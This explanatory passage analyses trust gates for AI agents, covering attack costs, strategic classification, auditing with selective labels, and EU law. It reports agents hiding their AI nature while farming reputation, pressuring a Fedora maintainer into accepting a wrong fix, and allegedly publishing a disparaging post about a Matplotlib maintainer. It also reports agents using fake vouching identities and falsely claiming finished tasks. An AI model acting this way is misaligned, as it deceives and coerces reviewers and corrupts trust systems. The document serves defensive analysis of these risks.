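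The deposits depend on proof of fraud. When only a quarter of the bad service produced such proof, the success rate was still just 8.7%, but the attackers made a small profit. The system also had a false-positive rate of 55%, so it would have penalised many honest agents. Zhang and colleagues say it would need better thresholds, a way to appeal, and human or institutional oversight before anyone used it for serious penalties.

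### What it costs to buy a profile

A host can compare gates by attack cost, which is the least an attacker must spend to get a profile past each one. In a hypothetical network, an attacker starts with all four scores at zero, and raising a score by 0.1 costs 50 for identity, 10 for reputation, 30 for community and 1 for engagement.

| Rule | Cheapest profile that passes | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
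| Mean of all four scores at least 0.5 | Reputation 1, engagement 1 | 110 |
| Mean of identity, reputation and community at least 0.5 | Reputation 1, community 0.5 | 250 |
| Every score at least 0.5 | 0.5 on everything | 455 |

Under the first rule, the attacker gets half of the required points from engagement at a cost of 10 and the other half from reputation at a cost of 100. Dropping engagement from the mean more than doubles the cost of the attack. With floors, the attacker can't avoid the expensive dimensions, such as identity, which costs 250, and community, which costs 150.

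A gate deters an attacker who is after money only if each admitted profile costs more than the attacker can extract through it before the host removes it. If that amount is 300, the floors deter an attacker with one agent, because meeting them costs 455. But one company registration can serve many agents, so the attacker pays 250 for identity once and then 205 for the other three scores of each agent. Two agents cost 660 and bring in 600. Three cost 865 and bring in 900, which makes the attack profitable, and with fifty agents the profit is 4,500. The host must therefore count identities with the same owner together. If it caps the total extracted through all of a principal's agents at 300, extra agents only add to the attacker's costs.

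Zhang and colleagues require each agent to post a deposit large enough that the amount the host can expect to seize, on average, covers the largest gain from a single attack. If the host can prove only one fraud in four and takes the whole deposit when it does, a possible gain of $20 calls for a deposit of $80. Agents with good reputations may post smaller deposits, but never less than this minimum, because otherwise an attacker could build a good record just to get the discount.

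These calculations leave out gains from outside the network. A back door in XZ Utils would have been worth far more to its author than any deposit the project could have charged. When the possible gain is that large, the host can't rely on deterrence and has to inspect the work itself.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. A school could use this to choose pupils, but parents who learned of the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads.

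The model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting candidates. Contestant sees the rule and may change a candidate's features at a known cost, but gains from doing so only if the cost is less than the value of acceptance. Jury wants to classify candidates by what they were like before the changes.

A host's best response is to expect gaming and raise the bar. Suppose the host wants to admit agents whose evidence would cost at least 400 to produce, and admission is worth 100 to every agent. The host sets the bar at 500. An agent at 420 pays 80 for extra evidence and gets in. An agent at 390 would have to pay 110, which is more than admission is worth, so it stays out. The bar sorts the agents correctly even though some of them game it, but deserving agents between 400 and 500 have to spend money on extra evidence just to get in.

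If each feature has a fixed price per unit, Jury can do as well as possible by weighting each feature in proportion to its price. In the invented network, the weights are 50/91 for identity, 10/91 for reputation, 30/91 for community and 1/91 for engagement. An attacker starting from zero must then spend 455 to reach a weighted mean of 0.5, whichever scores it buys, the same as under the floors. However, an agent with a perfect identity score and nothing else would pass with 0.55. The proof also assumes that candidates can swap features freely, for example by returning a firm's registration for a refund and spending the money on reputation. Firms can't do that, so a host has good reason to keep separate floors.

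A more serious problem for trust gates is the assumption that admission is worth the same to everyone. Suppose the bar is a score of 500, and each point an agent adds to its score costs $1. If admission is worth $20 to an honest agent and a cheat expects to steal $200, an honest agent with a score of 420 won't pay the $80 needed to reach the bar, but a cheat with a score of 350 will pay $150. Raising the bar then keeps out honest agents and still admits cheats. A higher bar will help only once the host limits what a cheat can gain, for example by holding payments.

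Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware, for instance, makes the message useless to the spammer. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimates were rough. A host can likewise look for features that attackers can't fake without giving up the attack. For example, accepting payment only after a long inspection period is better evidence of an agent's trustworthiness than posting every day.

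### When a rule draws out real work

Hardt and colleagues count any effort to pass a classifier as gaming, but some of that effort may be useful. A restaurant that wants to rank higher on a review site can pay for fake reviews, or it can improve its food. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a scoring rule can make people choose real improvement.

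The paper's main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Its numbers also work for a marketplace. An hour of good work raises an agent's reputation and community standing by 2 points each, because satisfied buyers accept the work and vouch for the agent. An hour spent on fake reviews raises reputation by 3, and an hour spent arranging vouches raises community standing by 3. If the host looks only at reputation, fake reviews are the better use of time. If it adds the two scores with equal weight, an hour of good work earns 4 points and an hour of either kind of faking earns 3, so good work is the better use of time even though it isn't the fastest way to raise either score.

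A rule can achieve this if faking the result of an hour's work takes more than an hour. Here faking it takes 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 hours, so a suitable pair of weights exists. If the fakes took less than an hour in total, no weights would work, and Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no other rule that rewards higher scores would work either, however complicated.

Software can produce fakes very quickly. A program that raised either score by 20 points an hour would match an hour of good work in 12 minutes. Fake ratings on some public registries cost a fraction of a cent, so a host that relies on those registries can't solve the problem by adjusting weights. It has to make faking slower or more expensive, for instance by counting only ratings from unrelated principals who paid. Agents also speed up honest work, though, so faking has an advantage only if it still takes less time or money for the same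 gain.

In this model people always want a higher score, but an agent at a gate only needs to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to candidates who put in just enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability and who may not fully understand the rule. The basic difficulty remains, because a candidate who only wants to pass has even less reason to choose the harder way.

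A rule may get an agent to do real work while it is earning its rights, but the agent may still cheat afterwards. Neither model was built to prevent this. Jia Tan, for example, made useful contributions to XZ Utils before adding a backdoor to it.

### Contribution records in open source

Open-source maintainers have reason to care about contributors' reputations because some of the work is hard to check. Laine, Moreno and colleagues (2025) note that maintainers can judge whether a proposed change is correct but struggle to judge its effect on security. They propose a system that would score contributors' security reputation. Such a score would help most where inspection is weak, but that is also where a contributor can gain most by building a good record and then abusing the trust it earns.

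Agents have begun to build such records. In February 2026, an agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, offering help. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), it introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and cited changes that OpenClaw had accepted from it. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the account had proposed over 100 changes in two weeks, some of which large projects such as Nx had accepted. The account was also looking for paid work and did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI.

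Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, calls this "reputation farming" and warns that it could lead to attacks on important software. But Socket found nothing malicious in the contributions, and they passed human review. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's standard, the projects' rules had produced real work. The agent behaved much like a freelancer looking for customers, except that it hid that it was an AI. The case shows how fast an agent can build a record, but there is no evidence that anyone planned to misuse that record.

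Cabunoc Mayes writes on GitHub's blog that clean code and a quick response used to suggest that a contributor had taken the time to understand a project. These signals are weaker now that AI can produce both in seconds, though each accepted change is still evidence of what the agent can do.

In another case, an agent relied on an existing contributor's record instead of building its own. Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, reported that the contributor's account was making erratic changes to bug reports, apparently through an AI system. Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* says the account was allegedly compromised. According to It's FOSS, the agent also proposed an incorrect fix to Fedora's installer, Anaconda, and kept answering a maintainer's objections until the maintainer gave in. The team later undid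 the fix, but a release had already included two related changes.

Fedora's policy holds the human contributor fully responsible for AI-assisted work. This is sensible when contributors run their own agents, but it holds the wrong person responsible if an intruder was using the account. The reported pressure on the maintainer also shows that an agent can get past a human reviewer by outlasting them. A project could limit how many replies an agent may post about one change, or require a second reviewer after a long dispute.

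### Whether to publish the rule

If a host publishes its rule, cheats know exactly what to buy. When the host announces floors of 0.5, an attacker in the invented network pays only 455. If the attacker knows only that the floors lie between 0.4 and 0.8, the safe choice is to buy 0.8 on everything, which costs 728. Keeping the exact floors secret therefore raises the attack cost by 60% without any change to the gate.

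The advantage may not last because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from decisions. An attacker who can create accounts with chosen scores can find a floor by halving the range with each attempt. Finding one floor to within 0.01 takes seven attempts, so finding all four takes 28. Testing the identity floor would be hard, but testing the engagement floor would take almost no effort. An honest newcomer with one account can't experiment like this and has to guess. Kleinberg and Raghavan also object that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

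Keeping a good rule secret also undermines its purpose, because members can't respond to an incentive they don't know about. If a host refuses an agent, the agent can't correct a mistake without knowing what counted against it. Still, Hardt and colleagues accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well.

It seems best to publish what an agent must do to earn a right and keep some methods of detecting fakes private. Honest members need to know that trading requires a reputation of 0.9, but not which patterns in the timing of ratings lead the host to suspect a ring. But a wrongly suspected member can't answer evidence they haven't seen, so someone independent should be able to review it. The host should also assume that cheats will soon learn a gate's floors, and that any gate that depends on hiding them will then fail.

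### Manipulation that nobody ordered

An agent might also start manipulating its reputation while pursuing an ordinary goal, without a human attacker directing it. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an agent finds that it can raise its reputation by registering many identities that vouch for one another. Another agent mistakes it for a popular counterparty and goes ahead with the deal, while genuine warnings get lost among the fake endorsements. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had used fake identities.

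A dispute at Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, comes closest to a documented false complaint by an agent. The maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected an agent's contribution because the project wasn't accepting submissions from AI. The agent then allegedly published a disparaging blog post about him, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) reports that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the post, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh described the episode as the agent's attempt to "bully its way into your software". Willison took the reply as a sign of the agent's autonomy, but the reply alone doesn't show whether the owner had asked for it or written instructions that made it likely.

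A host usually can't tell whether an agent or its principal thought of a scheme, but most defences work either way. If the host counts endorsements by principal, fifty fake identities belonging to one principal count once, whoever thought of them. Deposits are a less certain deterrent. The agent doesn't own the deposit, so the threat of losing it works only if the principal supervises the agent or the agent takes the principal's losses into account. A more direct barrier is to require the principal to approve every new account with a key that the agent can't use. An agent that thought of the scheme in Reid and colleagues' example would then have to ask its principal for fifty signatures.

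## How a trust gate is audited

Most defences against gaming burden honest members, for example with a deposit, a waiting period or a second review. To find out whether a gate is worth that burden, an auditor has to compare its decisions with the rule and with what the agents did. The audit answers four questions, each with its own procedure.

| Question | Procedure | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
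| Did the host apply its rule as stated? | Recompute a random sample of decisions | The rule in force on each date, with the scores and logs behind each decision |
| Do the scores predict conduct? | Compare scores with what agents did afterwards | Later outcomes, including some for agents the gate would normally refuse |
| What does it cost to get a fake profile through? | Attack the gate on a fixed budget, and rescore agents without suspect feedback | Test accounts, money and the raw feedback |
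| Who is wrongly refused, and can they appeal? | Compare refusals between groups, and follow appeals to the end | Refused applications and the record of appeals |

The answers can differ widely. A host that faithfully applies a useless rule does well on the first question and badly on the second.

### Recomputing decisions

Suppose the marketplace refused to let an agent trade after buyers had accepted 37 of its 41 jobs. The auditor looks up the rule in force that day, recomputes the reputation score as 37/41, or 0.902, and finds that it meets the published minimum of 0.9. If the agent's identity level was also high enough, the host either made a mistake or used an unpublished criterion.

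The auditor should choose which decisions to sample, because a host could otherwise pick ones it knows to be correct. The host could also leave awkward refusals out of the log. One safeguard is to give every applicant a signed, dated receipt, so the auditor can check applicants' receipts against the log.

Under AGTP, the proposed agent protocol, a host can use a score's signature and date to verify who issued it and when, but can't recompute the score if the issuer keeps the formula secret. Hood concedes that a compromised issuer can give any score to any agent under its authority, and that the protocol can't prevent this. He suggests that hosts take scores from several independent issuers, or that issuers enter their scores in a public log. With such a log, an auditor would at least notice an agent whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.9 overnight.

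An auditor may also want to recompute what an agent did. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a scheme in which a verifier reruns the agent's declared model on the recorded input and compares the results. An agent can commit to an exact match or a statistical one, and it drops one trust tier if it commits to neither. The sender signs each input so that the receiving agent can't substitute another one later.

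That safeguard relies on an honest sender. If two agents in a praise ring sign the papers for a sham job, the rerun will still match. Every kind of recomputation has this weakness. If an agent has padded its record with 60 invented jobs to reach 0.9, every auditor who recomputes the score will get 0.9, even though buyers accepted only three in four of its real jobs.

### A recomputable trust protocol

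*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a protocol for groups whose members distrust one another and the gatekeeper that controls admission. The protocol is meant to let any member check, without having to trust an inspector, that the gatekeeper followed its published rules.

One part of the system compares each action an agent proposes with an authorisation signed by a principal, then signs a verdict. The authorisation might allow the agent to place orders between 8:00 and 20:00, at most 20 times an hour, and only with partners whose trust score is at least 60. Anyone with the same records can recompute the verdict. The party relying on it still decides whether to block the action.

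The other part, the Combined Evidence Protocol, concerns the operators that have adopted a shared set of rules. It returns "yes" only if five conditions all hold:

1. At least 31 days have passed since the thresholds were published, and no qualified party has objected.
2. At least 101 operators have passed the checks for fake identities.
3. These operators form at least four independent clusters.
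4. No operator holds more than 10% of the voting weight.
5. No cluster holds more than 33% of it.

An attacker could inflate a simple headcount with fake operators, so Kroehl requires all five conditions at once. The system stores the underlying data permanently and puts a fingerprint of the data on several blockchains. Anyone with access can download the data, check it against the fingerprint and run the same short calculation.

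Meeting the five conditions does not show that a gatekeeper followed its own admission rules, although Kroehl presents the protocol as a way to verify this. The conditions describe who has adopted the rules and how independent those adopters are. All five could hold on a day when the host wrongly refused an applicant. Someone would have to recompute the refusal to expose the mistake. The signed verdicts could help, but only if the host wrote its admission rule in a form the system can evaluate.

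The test for independent clusters may also be easy to pass. It merges two operators into one cluster if their endorsers overlap by more than 0.8. If this is the standard Jaccard measure, the overlap is the number of members who endorse both operators divided by the number who endorse either. Two fake operators with ten endorsers each, eight of them shared, have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, so the attacker needs only two separate endorsers for each fake to make them count as independent.

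Other filters might catch a ring of colluding agents. The registry penalises most agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three lines of business, and it carries an operator's violations over to new accounts. It also requires two signatures on every recorded dealing. Kroehl says this forces a forger to steal keys, which is true if the forger invents a dealing with somebody else's agent, but a ring already owns both keys and doesn't need to steal any.

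Kroehl offers a working system as evidence. Its registry has run since March 2026 in eight lines of business, and the five-condition calculation can run on a test network, with lower thresholds of 11 operators and three clusters. But the registry holds only dozens of agents and endorsements, and the full protocol needs a register of operators and the use of several blockchains, neither of which is in place yet. Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested the fake-identity filters under attack, and an outside security audit is only planned. His own company runs the registry, and in the first phase only verifiers who have signed a data-processing agreement may recompute the result.

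### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Suppose 10,000 agents apply to the marketplace and 2% of them would do harm. The gate stops 90% of the harmful agents and 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Admitted | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

About 73% of the refusals are mistaken (490 of 670), even though the gate reduces the harmful share from 2% to 0.2%. Harmless applicants outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly refusing 5% of them produces more refusals than correctly refusing most of the harmful ones. To reduce mistakes to half of all refusals, the host would have to cut the false-refusal rate from 5% to about 1.8%.

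Even very accurate systems have this problem when harm is rare. The payment company Stripe says in *How we built it* that about one in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that its fraud filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked payments. About half of the filter's blocks would be mistaken even if it caught every fraud, and about two-thirds would be mistaken if it caught half of them.

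A gate with many mistaken refusals can still be worthwhile. If a harmless sale gains $4 and a harmful one loses $20, the marketplace's gate prevents losses of $3,600 and blocks gains of $1,960. For posting, where both amounts were $1 in the earlier example, the same gate prevents losses of $180 and blocks gains of $490, so the host would do better to let everyone post.

### The missing record of refused agents

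A real host sees only the bottom row of that table, and it learns which of those agents were harmful only when the harm comes to light. It knows that 20 of the 9,330 agents it admitted did harm, but not how the 670 it refused would have behaved. A gate that refused 670 agents at random from a population with only about 21 harmful ones would leave the same record.

*The Selective Labels Problem* explains this problem with the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help. Mansouri (2026) shows in *Hidden Tails* that two opposite accounts of the missing cases can fit exactly the same records, however many there are.

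The host could guess the missing outcomes by fitting a model to admitted agents and applying it to refused ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses this approach and notes that it requires an added assumption. The usual one is that agents with the same profile behave alike, whether or not the gate admitted them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a further problem when the decision-maker saw something that the records lack. If a human reviewer refused an agent over an odd email from its principal that nobody logged, a model would treat that agent like any other with the same scores.

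Mansouri instead calculates how much the answer could change if the assumption is wrong. Suppose 5% of admitted agents with a certain profile did harm. If the odds of harm among refused agents with the same profile are between half and twice the odds among those admitted, then between 2.6% and 9.5% of the refused agents would have done harm. The host can't tell from the records whether a factor of two is the right limit, so it has to justify that limit from other knowledge.

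The calculation also requires the gate to have admitted some agents of every kind. A gate with a fixed minimum score rejects every agent below it, so those agents can't be compared with admitted agents that have the same scores.

Other hosts may have some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker may admit someone another would refuse. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction that relies on the same differences. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 similar applications, and the lenient one admits 900 while the strict one admits 800. To test a new rule, the auditor takes the lenient reviewer's 900, removes the 100 that the rule ranks as riskiest, and compares the harm done by the remaining 800 with that done by the strict reviewer's 800.

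The comparison between reviewers is fair if applications are assigned to them at random. It is much less reliable between marketplaces, because a cheat will look for the one with the weakest gate.

### Admitting a small random share

The most direct remedy is to let in a few agents that the gate would refuse. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how Stripe added a little randomness to its decisions about suspicious payments. A blocked payment can't lead to a refund or a dispute, so Stripe otherwise couldn't tell whether blocking it was right. Without the randomness, Stripe would also have trained each new model mostly on the fraud that the previous model had missed.

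If the marketplace admitted one in ten of its 670 refused agents, it would let in 67, of which about 49 would be harmless and 18 harmful. Each would represent ten refused agents, so the marketplace could estimate the share of mistaken refusals to within about ten percentage points. If each agent were limited to a single $1 job, the 18 harmful agents could steal $18 in total, which the host could repay.

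Tight limits keep the host's losses small but distort the experiment. A patient cheat will deliver a $1 job, and the host will count that agent as harmless. The sample therefore shows only how refused agents behave when there is little to steal. The host could let some of these agents move on to larger jobs, but it would risk losing more money.

Attackers can also exploit the lottery by opening many accounts. If it admits one in ten refused accounts, someone with fifty can expect to get five in, so the host should draw principals instead of accounts. It should exclude anyone with a proven record of fraud. It also shouldn't grant votes or the right to vouch by lottery, because money can't easily repair the damage if they are misused.

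In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, a random exploration share of 8% lowered the score by about half a percent in populations of a million borrowers. The loss from randomness at a trust gate could be much larger, because admitting a thief does more damage than a badly chosen collection attempt.

A purely random sample may not be the best use of a limited budget. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and recovered some of them. Recovering 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the ambiguity about the largest losses, while choosing the cases that would remove the most ambiguity for their cost removed a median of 61%. But these outcomes already existed, and a refused agent would have outcomes to recover only if it had worked on another network.

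Inspecting only the agents that seem likely to cause trouble would also be unwise. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims may learn the wrong signs of fraud. It suggests choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to how suspicious it looks. A host could choose admitted agents for inspection the same way.

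Once the auditor has outcomes from both sides of the bar, they can check the scores. If the host expected a group of agents to behave well 92% of the time and only 85% did, the scores are too generous. The auditor also needs to check the outcomes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five agent configurations on 108 benchmark tasks. Every model had some passing results with no traceable work behind them and sometimes falsely claimed to have finished. Over five runs, between 18% and 46% of tasks changed score band. An auditor should therefore have some accepted jobs redone before treating acceptance as proof of good work.

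These results go out of date when the host changes its rule, so the host needs a new sample after each change. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a decision-maker whose published rule affects both who applies and whose outcomes it sees.

### Attacking the gate on a budget

An auditor can estimate the attack cost by paying people to attack. The host might give an outside team $500 and a month to get as many agents as it can past the bar for trading. The team knows the published rule, but the staff who run the gate don't know which accounts are the team's. The host supplies the buyers that the fake agents try to cheat, so no honest member loses money. Afterwards the team reports the cheapest profile that passed and how much its agent could have stolen.

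If the gate stops every harmful agent in an audit, more attempts make the result stronger evidence that the gate works. A gate that admits 1% of harmful agents has a 0.99^*n* chance of stopping *n* independent ones in a row. This chance falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so the team needs about 300 trials without an admission to conclude with 95% confidence that the false-admission rate is below 1%. If one agent gets in, the team needs 473 trials in total for the same conclusion.

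The trials have to be independent. Three hundred copies of one fake profile are little more than a single trial. The result also holds only for the kinds of attack the team tried, in roughly the proportions it tried them. If all 300 agents relied on fake reviews, the test doesn't show how the gate handles accounts that an attacker buys. Splitting the trials among five methods, 60 each, tests more kinds of attack but supports only a limit of about 5% for each method.

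A month is also too short for a slow attack like the one on XZ Utils, but the team could imitate one by buying some older accounts.

Rescoring takes less work and needs no fake accounts. It applies Xiong and colleagues' removal test to the gate's decisions. Suppose an agent may trade because buyers accepted 47 of its 50 jobs, and the auditor suspects that one person controls the buyers behind 25 of those acceptances. Without those 25, the record is 22 of 25, or 0.88, and the agent loses the right to trade. The auditor repeats this for every agent and counts how many rights change. If many change, the gate depends heavily on doubtful feedback, although the auditor's suspicion may be wrong in any particular case.

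### Wrongful refusals and appeals

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 harmless applicants are newcomers, and they account for 300 of the 490 mistaken refusals. The gate wrongly refuses 30% of harmless newcomers but only about 2% of everyone else. An auditor should make the same comparison for agents whose principals have no official documents and for agents that serve a small language community.

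The auditor faces the selective labels problem again, not knowing which refused newcomers were harmless. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to compare only accepted cases, and fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. But if those predictions are less accurate for newcomers, the comparison will be wrong for the group the auditor is worried about. A random sample that includes enough refused newcomers is safer.

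Appeals correct individual mistakes. They are useful only if the agent receives reasons specific enough to answer and can submit new evidence, and if the reviewer did not make the original decision and can reverse it. Suppose 40% of the wrongly refused agents appeal (196 agents), as do 20% of the harmful ones (36 agents). If reviewers reinstate 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, they let in 157 harmless agents and about four harmful ones. Mistaken refusals fall from 490 to 333, and risk increases slightly.

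Nearly 300 harmless agents in this example never appeal. Their principals may not know that they can, or may think appealing isn't worth the trouble, so a low number of appeals doesn't mean the gate makes few mistakes. A principal can also use software to write thousands of appeals, so the host may need to limit how many each principal can file.

### Independence, access and privacy

An auditor whom the host pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. It would be better if the members, or an insurer that covers their losses, appointed the auditor for a fixed term and published the findings, whatever they were.

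An independent auditor is of little use without access. With only a few accounts, the auditor can attack the gate but can't recompute its decisions about other agents. With the logs, the auditor can recompute those decisions and rescore agents. To measure whether the scores predict conduct, the auditor also needs the host to admit some agents it would otherwise refuse. The auditor should see the host's private methods for detecting fakes too, under a duty of confidentiality, because the host could hide an unfair criterion among them.

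Publishing the logs is the easiest way to give everyone access, but a full log shows whom each agent dealt with, and therefore much of what its principal buys and from whom. Replacing names with ordinary fingerprints doesn't help much, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of every company in a public register and look for matches. Kroehl's design uses keyed commitments, which are fingerprints that nobody can compute without a secret key. If someone has the right to have their data erased, the system destroys the key, and nobody can then link the fingerprint on the blockchain to them.

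Kroehl's claim that this reconciles permanent verification with the right to erasure is only partly true. After the key is gone, an auditor can still confirm that nobody has altered the record, but can't tell whose it was or whether two erased records belonged to the same company, which the auditor would need to know to check for fake identities. A business partner may also be able to recognise an agent from the pattern of its dealings.

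A compromise is to publish the fingerprints, show the full records only to the auditor, and have the auditor publish totals. Members then have to trust the auditor, which Kroehl's protocol was meant to avoid.

### When a score on an agent becomes a score on a person

European law gives some people and companies rights against a gate, but most of these rights depend on whether the score concerns a human being. The EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify "natural persons or groups of persons" over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Neither an agent nor the logistics firm is a natural person. But if a hobbyist runs one agent under a personal credential, the agent's record is largely a record of what the hobbyist does with it. A host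 that applies the agent's score to all of the hobbyist's accounts is in effect scoring the hobbyist.

Even then, the ban applies only if the score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment. According to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these are treatment in social contexts unrelated to the one the data came from, and treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. The recital still allows lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. A marketplace that stops an agent from trading because it cheated in trades is probably safe. A lender that refuses someone a loan because their agent posted rubbish on a forum is much closer to what the ban covers. This is a reason not to use one trust profile for everything. A plain average of job results may not count as an AI system.

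Nobody knows exactly what the bans cover. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and a year later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers more ordinary refusals. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Losing the right to post is probably not significant enough. A freelancer who earns a living through an agent has a much better case if a gate shuts the agent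 out. A company generally has no rights under this article.

Responsibility may fall on whoever calculated the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a woman credit. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In Hood's design, one company issues the score and the recipient sets the threshold. If hosts nearly always follow the score, the issuer can't avoid Article 22 by pointing out that someone else made the final decision.

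In February 2025, the same court also made secret formulas harder to defend. It ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or a court must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

The Digital Services Act protects companies as well as people. A hosting service that removes a user's content or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms must give reasons and say whether it used automated means. Online platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and can't let software alone decide the complaints. Small companies are mostly exempt from the complaints rule. If the marketplace suspended the logistics firm's agent over its listings, the firm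 could probably demand reasons and complain. Its right to do so is much less clear if the gate refuses its agent a vote because of a community score of 0.4, since the host hasn't taken away anything the agent had.
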